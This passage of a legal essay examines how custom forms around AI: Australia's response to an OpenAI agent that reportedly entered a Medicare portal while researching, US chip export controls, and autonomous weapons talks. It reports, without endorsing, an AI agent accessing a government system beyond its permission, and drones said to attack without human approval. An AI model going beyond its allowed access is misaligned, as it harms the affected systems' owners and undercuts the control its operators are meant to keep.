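Australia objected loudly to OpenAI about the breach, and Albanese raised it with Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Ministers do not appear to have publicly accused the United States of breaking international law. The EU also directed its questions to companies, under an EU statute. In the legal sense, a protest tells another state that its conduct or claim is unlawful or not accepted, and neither response did that.

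Australia conceded nothing by not protesting to the United States. Such silence could ordinarily be risky, because the Commission considers a failure to protest particularly significant when a state knows of concrete action that immediately harms its interests. But here there was no state action to protest against and no claim of right to reject. OpenAI did not say that its agent was entitled to enter the portal. It called the incident unintentional, according to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

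The responses are still state practice on a different question, how far a country may regulate foreign AI developers. The Commission gives considered statements more weight than remarks made in the heat of the moment, so the November plans are better evidence than the September rebuke. If Australia makes it an offence to let an AI model cause harm there, it will apply its criminal law to decisions engineers made in California.

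The Lotus case supports Australia's right to do this. Australia could argue that the harm occurred on an Australian server, just as the harm in that case occurred on a Turkish ship. The same judgment would prevent Australian police from collecting evidence at OpenAI's offices without American permission.

Such laws could also start a customary rule, like Truman's, that every state may exclude foreign AI agents from its government's systems. Australia has not yet claimed this as a right under international law. It could do so in one sentence when it introduces the legislation planned for 2027.

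### When a company's act is the state's

The United States would be responsible for the agent's conduct only if the law treated that conduct as the country's own. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs and of anyone using governmental powers given to them by its national law. The same two tests apply to state practice. A state is also responsible for what people do on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

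Control is difficult to prove. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice did not hold the United States responsible for everything the contras did, despite US support for them, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States effectively controlled the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, a developer's government contracts, export licences or subsidies are very weak evidence of control. Nothing in the public record suggests that an American official told OpenAI's agent to research Australian medical spending, let alone to enter the portal.

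Adoption is easier to recognise. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and kept it going. The International Court of Justice held that this turned the militants' conduct into acts of the Iranian state. If a government praised an intrusion by a company's AI agent into a rival's network and decided to keep using the access, it could become responsible for the intrusion in the same way. Expressing sympathy for the company would not be enough.

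The test of instructions will be the hardest to apply to AI agents. Suppose Norland hires a company to gather public shipping data, and the company's agent breaks into a port's computers to find more. If Norland's navy had run the agent, Norland would be responsible even though the agent exceeded its orders, because states answer for their own organs in such cases. For contractors, the Commission's commentary distinguishes conduct that was an integral part of the operation from conduct that was only incidental to it and escaped the state's control. Norland would say that the break-in was a malfunction. The port's government would say that Norland ordered the data and that breaking in was how the agent got it. Existing cases do not settle which is right, because they concern people, who can be asked how they understood their orders.

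A government may also be responsible for its own failure to act. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that damaged British warships, because it found that Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The court did not find that Albania had laid them. It said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

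This duty would help states such as Australia more than the rules on control would, because most leading AI developers have a home government that could regulate them. But the duty depends on what a state knows. Even OpenAI seems to have recognised the June breach only weeks later, so it is hard to argue that the United States knowingly allowed it. States also disagree about whether the duty binds them online, and the UN's version for cyberspace is a voluntary norm.

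### Who could settle it

A WTO complaint against a broad exception such as Japan's would give the most direct answer on scraping. A panel would have to decide whether copying almost everything for one purpose is a special case, and whether selling training licences has become a normal way of using a work. It might also have to decide what other members' silence meant. Governments could state in the TRIPS council, without waiting for a complaint, whether they think their own and each other's exceptions meet the three-step test. A ruling for Google by the EU's top court would carry less authority abroad, but it would commit 27 countries to one reading of the test if the judges relied on it.

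For AI agents, the missing evidence is an exchange between governments. Suppose an agent from an American company entered another Australian system next year, and Australia told the United States it had a duty to prevent this. The United States could reply that it had no such duty, or that it had one and had met it. The second reply would be much better evidence of a binding duty than any fine on the company. If the United States instead defended the agent's entry as lawful, the company's conduct would have led a state to make a legal claim, which other governments would have reason to answer.

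## Whether a few powerful states can set the rule: exports of AI chips

Australia's planned AI laws may apply to engineers in California, but the United States already goes further with the chips that run AI models. It requires foreign companies to get its permission before selling certain foreign-made chips to buyers outside the United States. Most companies comply, and most governments let them, because hardly anyone can make an advanced AI chip without American software or machines. The question is whether this compliance can turn a few states' control of a scarce technology into law that binds everyone.

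### A claim over foreign-made goods

Governments generally accept that a state may regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals do abroad. They also accept laws against foreign conduct that harms a state or threatens its security, though they dispute the limits. American chip controls rely on another link to the United States, the technology used to make the goods. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item falls under American export law if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology or software.

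The current version for AI chips dates from a regulation of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Suppose a Taiwanese company designs a powerful AI chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and a Chinese cloud company orders ten thousand. No American takes part in the sale, but the rule still applies:

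1. The chip is powerful enough to appear on the American control list.
2. The designers used listed American software, or the factory uses machines built with American technology. Almost every factory that makes advanced chips has such machines.
3. The destination falls within the rule. The 2022 version covered sales to China, a 2023 rule added a limited group of other countries, and the 2025 version covers the whole world.
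4. The seller therefore needs an American licence to ship the chips from Taiwan to China.
5. If it ships them without one, the United States can fine it, prosecute any staff it can reach, and stop American companies from supplying it.

Under the Lotus judgment, American inspectors could not enter the Taiwanese factory unless Taiwan let them in. It is a separate question whether the United States may legislate about the sale. A lawyer who starts from the Lotus presumption would expect the other side to prove that international law prohibits such legislation. Many lawyers now think that a state needs a genuine connection with the conduct it regulates, and they could argue that a machine on the factory floor is too weak a connection.

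The best American argument is that because the United States could refuse to sell chipmaking machines at all, it may attach conditions to their sale. This argument works well against a factory that accepted the conditions, but less well against someone further down the supply chain who never agreed to them.

### Europe's protest in 1982

The United States had tried something similar four decades earlier. Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, and President Ronald Reagan responded with sanctions on the Soviet Union, which was about to build a gas pipeline from Siberia to western Europe. In June 1982 he extended controls on oil and gas equipment to cover foreign subsidiaries of American companies and European manufacturers that used American designs under licence, as Cogswell recounts in *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo*.

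Western European governments objected on legal grounds. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) called the new rules "sweeping extensions of US jurisdiction" that were unlawful under international law. The comments found that none of the accepted grounds for jurisdiction applied. They argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so a state cannot regulate people abroad just because they hold goods or technology that came from it. Some European companies had promised in their contracts to obey American export rules, but the comments denied that a private promise could enlarge a state's powers.

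Governments also acted on their objections. Britain issued an order applying its Protection of Trading Interests Act to the American rules. The trade minister, Peter Rees, told Parliament that this was an essential legal preliminary, according to Hansard (1982), and in August the government used the order to forbid several companies to comply with the rules. France ordered companies to honour their contracts. In September a judge in The Hague ordered a Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union, after finding no basis in international law for applying the American rules to the subsidiary.

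Reagan lifted the controls that November. The European protest was close to ideal because it was prompt, specific and made by the states directly affected. But the United States never conceded the legal point, so the protest only stopped anyone from claiming that Europe had accepted the American position.

### From Huawei to worldwide controls

In 2020 the United States widened the foreign direct product rule to cover chips that foreign factories made for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, stopped supplying Huawei that September. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened these rules a year later.

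China complained to the World Trade Organization about the chip controls in December 2022, but it based its complaint on trade agreements, which do not settle the customary limits on jurisdiction. European governments did not revive their arguments from 1982. An EU statute forbids European companies to obey a list of American sanctions laws, but the EU did not add the chip controls to that list.

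Japan and the Netherlands make machines that chip factories need, and in 2023, after talks with the United States, both restricted exports of them. They did so under their own laws and for goods leaving their own territory, which no one disputes they may do. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its controls to two older models made by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market. The United States had been controlling exports of those models itself, so the change returned that decision to the Dutch government. That month the United States also let countries escape its jurisdiction by adopting equivalent controls, through a licence exception described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*.

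The AI Diffusion Rule then set out to require licenses for exports of advanced chips to most of the world. It largely exempted close allies and limited exports to nearly everyone else, including many EU members. The European Commission said it was concerned and called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, but it did not call the rule unlawful.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the text stayed in the code of regulations. The United Nations' International Law Commission notes that how a state applies a law may matter more than the law's wording, so the unenforced parts are very weak evidence of state practice.

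American policy on chip sales to China also changed direction. In April 2025 the government halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier limits, and three months later it allowed them again, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review.

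US officials approved licences for nearly 900,000 AI chips for China in six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The records do not show that the chips arrived, since the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

Gulf states obtained chips by negotiation. In November 2025 the United States authorised G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. The Emirates had earlier promised to invest in American data centres.

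### China copies the method

In October 2025 China announced export controls based on the same idea. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the products' value. Rare earths are metals used in magnets and electronics, and China refines over 90% of the world's supply. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that these were the first Chinese rare-earth controls to apply to goods made overseas, as American chip controls had long done. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called them a "global supply-chain power grab".

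Within weeks, Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and China suspended the October controls for a year. In exchange, the United States suspended its new rule extending controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) records. On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China's April 2025 licensing rules for seven other rare earths remain in force.

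### The position in December 2026

A week later the United States expanded its controls again, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The new rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States.

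The largest change concerns renting chips instead of buying them. A data centre anywhere in the world may need a licence for its chips if it supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also applies when an owner changes how the chips are used later, even if that owner had no part in the original purchase. Data centres already serving such customers have ninety days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

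*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) justifies the rule as closing a way around existing limits. The Bureau relied on an American statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A statute can give an agency power under American law, but it does not determine what other countries must accept.

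China protested at once. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual term for laws that reach too far abroad. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's sovereignty, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement cites a rule of international law that the United States has broken. But China's 2021 regulations against such laws describe them as violating international law, so its legal position is fairly clear.

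The Southeast Asian governments responded much more mildly. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, reports that Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to break other countries' laws. A Thai minister promised closer scrutiny of data centres, and Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects. None is reported to have made a legal protest, but the rule was only weeks old, so it is too soon to infer anything from their silence.

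### Acceptance or pressure?

There is a serious case that the law is moving towards the American position. China rejects American jurisdiction over foreign-made goods but has written a rule based on the same theory. European governments treated that jurisdiction as a legal question in 1982 but as a matter of trade policy in 2025. The American claim is public and detailed, and the governments it affects have plenty of lawyers. If the conditions for acquiescence hold for any AI practice, they should hold for this one.

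Pressure also explains most of this evidence. A company that obeys keeps its access to American tools, and a government that adopts similar controls gets an exemption or more chips. In August 2025 the EU and the United States put this exchange in writing. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, after which the United States would "endeavor" to make the exports easier. As the Asylum case showed, a state that goes along with a rule because it is expedient is not acting out of *opinio juris*.

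Governments sometimes trade away rights they sincerely believe they have, so bargaining doesn't prove that a state lacks a legal view. What they say and do when they get nothing in return is better evidence. In its published guidelines on sanctions, the EU still condemns foreign laws that try to regulate people under European jurisdiction, and says they violate international law. To keep sensitive goods out of Russia, the EU required European exporters to forbid resale there in their contracts, and did not claim jurisdiction over the goods themselves. In February 2025 a Singaporean minister told parliament that the country had no legal obligation to enforce other states' unilateral export controls, although it expected companies to take them into account.

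China's imitation of US export controls also helps the United States less than it seems to. The United States and the Soviet Union came to defend each other's right to fly satellites. By contrast, the United States and China use the same method of controlling exports, but each calls the other's use of it illegitimate, so they have not agreed on a rule.

Pressure is therefore the better explanation so far. The American claim may still be stronger than it was in 1982, because it is now harder to say that a settled rule forbids this kind of jurisdiction. Without such a rule, the United States would be free to legislate, but other states would not be obliged to accept the results. A government could still order its companies to disobey, as Britain did, and Singapore would have no duty to enforce American licences.

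### Specially affected states

Those who think leading states should set the rule can appeal to the 1969 North Sea judgment, which required the practice of specially affected states before a treaty rule could quickly become custom. According to *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* (Heller, 2018), the United States has used this idea to claim a larger role for itself and other powerful states. In the nuclear weapons case, the United States told the International Court of Justice that custom could not arise over the objection of the nuclear powers. When the International Law Commission left the term "specially affected states" out of a draft in 2014, an American lawyer asked for it to be recognised.

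The Commission did include the term "specially affected States" in the final commentary, but added that it "should not be taken to refer to the relative power of States". It gave the example of foreign investment, where the practice of countries that receive the money counts as well as that of countries that send it. By the same reasoning, the states specially affected by chip controls include those that need the chips as well as those that make them. China must be one of these states, since it is the controls' main target.

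Even on the American reading, the doctrine would not let a few states make custom for everybody else. According to *The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine* (2018), acceptance by specially affected states is necessary for a new rule but not sufficient, so these states might be able to block a rule but not create one alone. In a 1974 dispute over fishing zones off Iceland, Judge Sture Petrén thought that constant protests from the states whose interests were threatened were enough to prevent a new rule. If he was right, China's protests are a large obstacle to the American claim.

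Critics doubt that the doctrine will be so even-handed in practice. *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation* (Sulaiman, 2025) describes the Indian scholar B. S. Chimni's view that the doctrine lets rich countries declare themselves specially affected and push others aside. Sulaiman thinks poorer countries can use it too, and cites Pakistan, which argued in the recent climate case before the International Court of Justice that "specially affected" is not a term reserved for the powerful. Heller also concludes that a coherent version of the doctrine would give the Global South considerable power over custom.

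They may be right, but nobody has established how to tell which states qualify as specially affected or how many of them must object. Two dissenting judges in the nuclear weapons case thought that every state was specially affected. One could say much the same about AI chips, since almost every country now needs them. If every state qualifies, the doctrine would add little to the ordinary requirement of widespread and representative practice, which the United States and a handful of chipmaking allies cannot meet alone.

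### Does supplying compute create a right to more?

Under customary international law, a country that depends on foreign compute, the chips and data centres that run AI, has no right to keep getting it. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that a state may stop trading with another when it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it to continue. Suppose Norland has relied for ten years on a foreign data centre that uses American chips to run its patrol boats, and the United States then refuses to license replacements. Norland would have a serious practical problem, but custom would not entitle it to the new chips.

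Norland might reply that ten years of supply had given it a legitimate expectation of continued supply. Bolivia made a similar argument in 2018, when it said that decades of Chilean statements had led it to expect negotiations over access to the sea. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument. It said that legitimate expectations appear in disputes between investors and states under investment treaties, but that no general principle of international law makes them a source of obligations between states.

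The United States has also been careful to keep its discretion. It stopped and restarted sales of the H20 within three months, and it decides case by case on the chips it now licenses for China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes guidance that applies the controls to companies headquartered in China even when they operate elsewhere. Given this record, no one could reasonably treat a licence this year as a promise of one next year.

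A right of access to chips would have to come from a treaty or a binding promise. The main world trade agreement restricts export bans, but the United States reads its security exception very broadly. A state can also bind itself by a public declaration if it clearly means to, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 about French statements on ending atmospheric nuclear tests. The 2025 US arrangement with the EU avoids this, because the words "intends" and "endeavor" don't commit either side to deliver any chips. A US president who publicly guaranteed an ally a fixed number of chips every year until 2035 would run a much greater risk of legally binding the United States.

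### What would settle it

Governments can comment on the new American rule until 19 January 2027. The European Community (1982) used the same kind of consultation to put its legal objections on record. If Brazil, Malaysia and several European states did the same, it would be very hard to argue that they had accepted American jurisdiction. If they asked only for exemptions, their comments would be weak evidence for or against acceptance.

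China's pause on its own controls ends nine days earlier. If China lets them take effect and demands a licence from, say, a South Korean company selling motors to an American factory, the United States could call the demand illegal, but that would damage the legal case for its own chip rules. If it instead accepted that China was entitled to regulate the sale and objected only to the policy, that would be the best evidence yet of a rule allowing both countries' controls.

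A court could also have to decide, as the judge in The Hague did. If a cloud company in Singapore sued a supplier that had cancelled an order for lack of an American licence, the judgment would be state practice on whether the licence requirement has any legal effect in Singapore.

The best evidence would come from a country that has other chip suppliers and little to fear from American penalties. If it told its companies to obey American export rules because international law entitles the United States to regulate their sales, pressure could not explain its position. If such countries instead begin to issue blocking orders as Chinese chips improve, then whether countries complied in the 2020s depended on who made the best chips.

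## Whether objection stops a rule: autonomous weapons

Few governments have objected to American chip controls in legal terms, but more than 150 have voted each year since 2023 for international action on autonomous weapons. Armies have kept buying and using the weapons. If a practice becomes law only when states accept it, this much opposition should prevent states from gaining a legal right to use them. But the United States and Russia oppose new limits, so a new ban is also hard to establish.

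### What the law of war already requires

Suppose Norland goes to war and arms its patrol boats. Each boat searches an area of sea and fires at any ship whose radar and sonar readings match those of an enemy warship. No treaty mentions such weapons, but the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) explains that states broadly agree existing law covers them.

Under the rule of distinction, Norland may aim only at fighters and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage Norland anticipates. The rule of precautions requires Norland to do everything feasible to check its targets and limit harm to civilians. These three rules are customary law and bind every state. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to review each new weapon and decide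 whether the law would forbid its use. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its armed forces review new weapons as a matter of policy.

Norland's officers can't apply these rules in the usual way, because they don't know which ship a boat will attack, or when. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, addresses this problem in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, last revised in March 2026. In the ICRC's view, the officers must judge before launch whether every strike the boat could carry out would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the boat operates. This may be possible if the boats target only warships, in waters without civilian traffic. It is much harder if they also target fishing vessels that the enemy has borrowed to carry troops, because such a vessel normally becomes a civilian object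 again once the troops leave.

Attacks on people are even harder to carry out lawfully. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to fire it. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic fighting in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also thinks a weapon is unlawful in all circumstances if its users can't understand, predict or explain what it will strike. That could rule out weapons that keep learning after launch.

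Some governments would not go this far, and the ICRC wants states to write these limits into a treaty. If existing law clearly banned every autonomous attack on people, a treaty ban would add little. It is safer to read existing law as banning some autonomous weapons, allowing others, and leaving many difficult cases to the commander who launches the weapon.

### What armies are known to have done

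The ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous only if it selects its own target. It includes landmines, even though they contain no AI. It does not include a drone that only steers itself or stays locked on a tank its pilot has chosen, although news reports often call any armed drone an autonomous weapon.

Apart from mines, the uses of autonomous weapons that armies acknowledge are fairly restrained. According to the ICRC, armies typically use them only against things such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians are present. Almost all the weapons have an operator who can intervene. The ICRC warns that these limits are loosening as armies develop swarms, build AI into targeting and use autonomous weapons to attack as well as defend.

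The evidence of less restrained use is patchy. The manufacturer of the Kargu-2 disputes the report of an unsupervised attack in Libya. In 2023 the Ukrainian maker of the Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* that its drones had attacked Russian vehicles without human approval on a small scale, but the company had a product to sell. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. Ukraine was describing its enemy's weapon, and the drone's ability to do this does not prove that Russian troops used it that way.

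*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes growing deployment of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and several African civil wars, but it counts drones of all kinds. People still fly most military drones by remote control, so the list overstates how often machines choose whom to attack.

The evidence is better for AI that recommends targets to people. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that AI had helped identify targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that people checked its suggestions. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* report that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

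Israel's use of such systems in Gaza is more disputed. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers as saying that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about twenty seconds on each target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts used a database to cross-check intelligence.

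A person orders the strike, so these systems are not autonomous weapons. That person must still take feasible precautions, and twenty seconds may be too short to check anything except the name on the screen.

### What governments want

By August 2026, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate an agreement based on a draft under discussion in Geneva, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the coalition that campaigns for a treaty. A year earlier, 42 states had said the same in a joint statement, as Reaching Critical Will (2025) reported in *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements*.

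Many supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The May 2025 version of the Geneva draft took this approach and would have banned weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects their users can't anticipate or control as the law requires. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) proposed also banning autonomous weapons that target people, and limiting the others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other states have called for a complete ban.

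Russia believes existing law is enough. In September 2026 its delegate told a preparatory meeting that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The delegate called human control important for complying with the law but wanted each state to decide what form it should take, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. China supports developing new rules but has defined the weapons it considers unacceptable very narrowly. For example, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started, which few armies would want.

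The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. It adopted a second in 2024, by 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions, and a third in 2025, by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions. The United States voted for the first two, then joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus in opposing the third. In October 2026, 163 states supported the latest resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

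None of these votes shows that states think autonomous weapons are already illegal. The 2023 resolution affirmed that international law applies to them and asked the UN Secretary-General to collect views. The 2025 resolution urged states to finish the Geneva draft with a view to future negotiations. A state that votes for these texts objects to leaving the weapons without specific rules, but it doesn't claim that such a rule already exists.

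### How the Geneva talks ended

The draft came from a group of government experts set up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has separate protocols for particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In early September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years, the experts agreed on a final report. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reports that nearly 130 countries accepted it. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, called this a "monumental result", according to the United Nations transcript. The text defines lethal autonomous weapons, confirms that the law of war applies to them, and requires control and human judgment to ensure that their users comply with it.

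The United States and Russia had weakened the text considerably on the last day. They removed a requirement that humans review AI-selected targets, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They also cut requirements for the weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, according to Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), which cites the *Washington Post*. Each country had brought about ten lawyers, and the smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to base treaty negotiations on the text.

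Türkiye put on record that the remaining references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" beyond the existing law of war, according to a United Nations transcript. It also said that they do not require constant direct human control of a weapon.

In November the parties to the convention met to decide what to do with the report. Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen reports. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind.

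The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November. Løvold writes that by about half past three that morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Løvold publishes with Lex International and is critical of the result, but news agencies described it similarly. Talks will continue for two more years, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

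### American policy and Britain's call

The United States has required some human judgment as a matter of policy since 2012. The current directive, from 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces to speed up their use of AI (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). He also ordered an update of the directive within ninety days, but the government had not published one by late September. "Autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition, and Noah Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions instead of replacing them.

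Meanwhile, the US armed forces are reorganising to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

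On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants a "Manchester Compact" on this when Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The proposal covers AI in general, and asking countries to agree on a principle suggests that they are not yet bound by it. In Geneva that September, Britain's delegation had asked for a new round of work that could "command broad support", well short of a ban. Burnham's call is therefore good evidence of British policy but weak evidence of what Britain thinks the law requires.

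### Is use creating a permission?

An army needs no new permission to use an autonomous weapon in a way that existing law allows. Norland may send its boats against enemy warships because nothing forbids it, just as Turkey was free to prosecute a French officer in the Lotus case. So anyone who says that use is creating a permission must mean something more, usually that existing prohibitions have weakened, so that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions now require less of armies that use these weapons.

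When armies acknowledge using autonomous weapons, they mostly supervise them and aim them at military equipment. Reported unsupervised attacks are few, poorly confirmed and sometimes denied, so they fall far short of the widespread and consistent practice that a customary rule requires.

There is even less sign that states accept a looser rule. No government appears to have claimed a legal right to let a machine choose human targets unsupervised. Russia says the law of war fully applies to autonomous weapons, and the United States requires its forces to follow that law when using them. Such statements confirm the existing rules, as in the Nicaragua case. Over 150 states have also called for more restrictions.

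Anderson and Waxman expected practice and published policy to shape the rules gradually, and that could still happen through the interpretation of "feasible". The law requires feasible precautions but does not specify how much checking that involves. Suppose Norland's officers receive 500 recommended targets a day and approve each one in twenty seconds. Norland could say that modern war allows no more checking than this. If other armies worked the same way and governments treated it as proper care, this could become subsequent practice under the 1977 protocol, and the duty would shrink without any change to the text.

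Opposition to autonomous weapons gives less protection against hurried human approval of AI recommendations. The Geneva talks were about autonomous weapons, but a person approves each of Norland's 500 strikes. The reference to human review that the United States and Russia removed from the draft would have helped only if it had defined a proper review. Governments have objected less clearly to hurried approval than to fully autonomous weapons, so hurried approval is more likely to loosen the law of targeting.

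The best evidence for a permission would be a state that admitted deploying a weapon that chose human targets by itself, defended this as lawful and won broad acceptance, including from states whose people such weapons might attack. A court could also provide strong evidence. It might acquit a commander who had approved hundreds of AI-selected targets, on the ground that states now accept a few seconds of checking as a feasible precaution. If governments endorsed that judgment, the law would have changed.

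### Submarines and the Dönitz judgment

The history of submarine warfare shows how a rule can survive widespread violation. A 1936 protocol barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. The main naval powers, including Germany, accepted the rule. But a submarine has little room for passengers and is easy to destroy on the surface, so captains had strong military reasons to attack without warning.

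In the Second World War, navies on both sides attacked merchant ships without warning. German submarines sank merchant ships on a huge scale. In May 1940 the British Admiralty announced it would sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan from the day it entered the war.

After the war, the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its navy. In written answers to Dönitz's lawyer, the American admiral Chester Nimitz confirmed what the United States had done in the Pacific and said that Japan's surprise attacks had justified it.

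In its October 1946 judgment, the tribunal did not convict Dönitz for attacks on British armed merchant ships. Britain had armed them, told them to report submarines by radio and ordered them to ram submarines if they could, so they had become part of its war effort. But the tribunal found that Germany had broken the 1936 protocol by sinking neutral ships without warning in zones it had declared, and that Dönitz's orders on survivors also violated it.

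However, the tribunal said that, because of what Britain and the United States had done, Dönitz's sentence was "not assessed on the ground of his breaches" of submarine law. He received ten years in prison for other crimes.

Bode and Huelss are right that unrestricted submarine warfare undermined an accepted norm, since the rule protected very few sailors during the war. But the rule was still law when the war ended. Governments had defended their attacks as retaliation or pointed to armed merchant ships, without claiming a general right to sink civilian vessels on sight. The tribunal could therefore treat the attacks as breaches, even though the judges thought it unfair to punish an admiral for something the other side had also done.

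The war changed how the rule applied in practice. The US Navy's manual still includes it but allows attacks without warning on merchant ships integrated into the enemy's war effort, which goes well beyond the two exceptions in the 1936 text. Rules on autonomous weapons could develop the same way. States may keep saying that people must control the use of force while accepting more and more situations in which a person does very little.

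The judgment also shows a risk for countries that oppose these weapons. If both sides in a war use autonomous weapons unlawfully, a later court may find that both broke the law but hesitate to punish one side's commanders. The rule would still be law, but anyone thinking of breaking it would have less reason to fear punishment.

### Is a duty of human control emerging?

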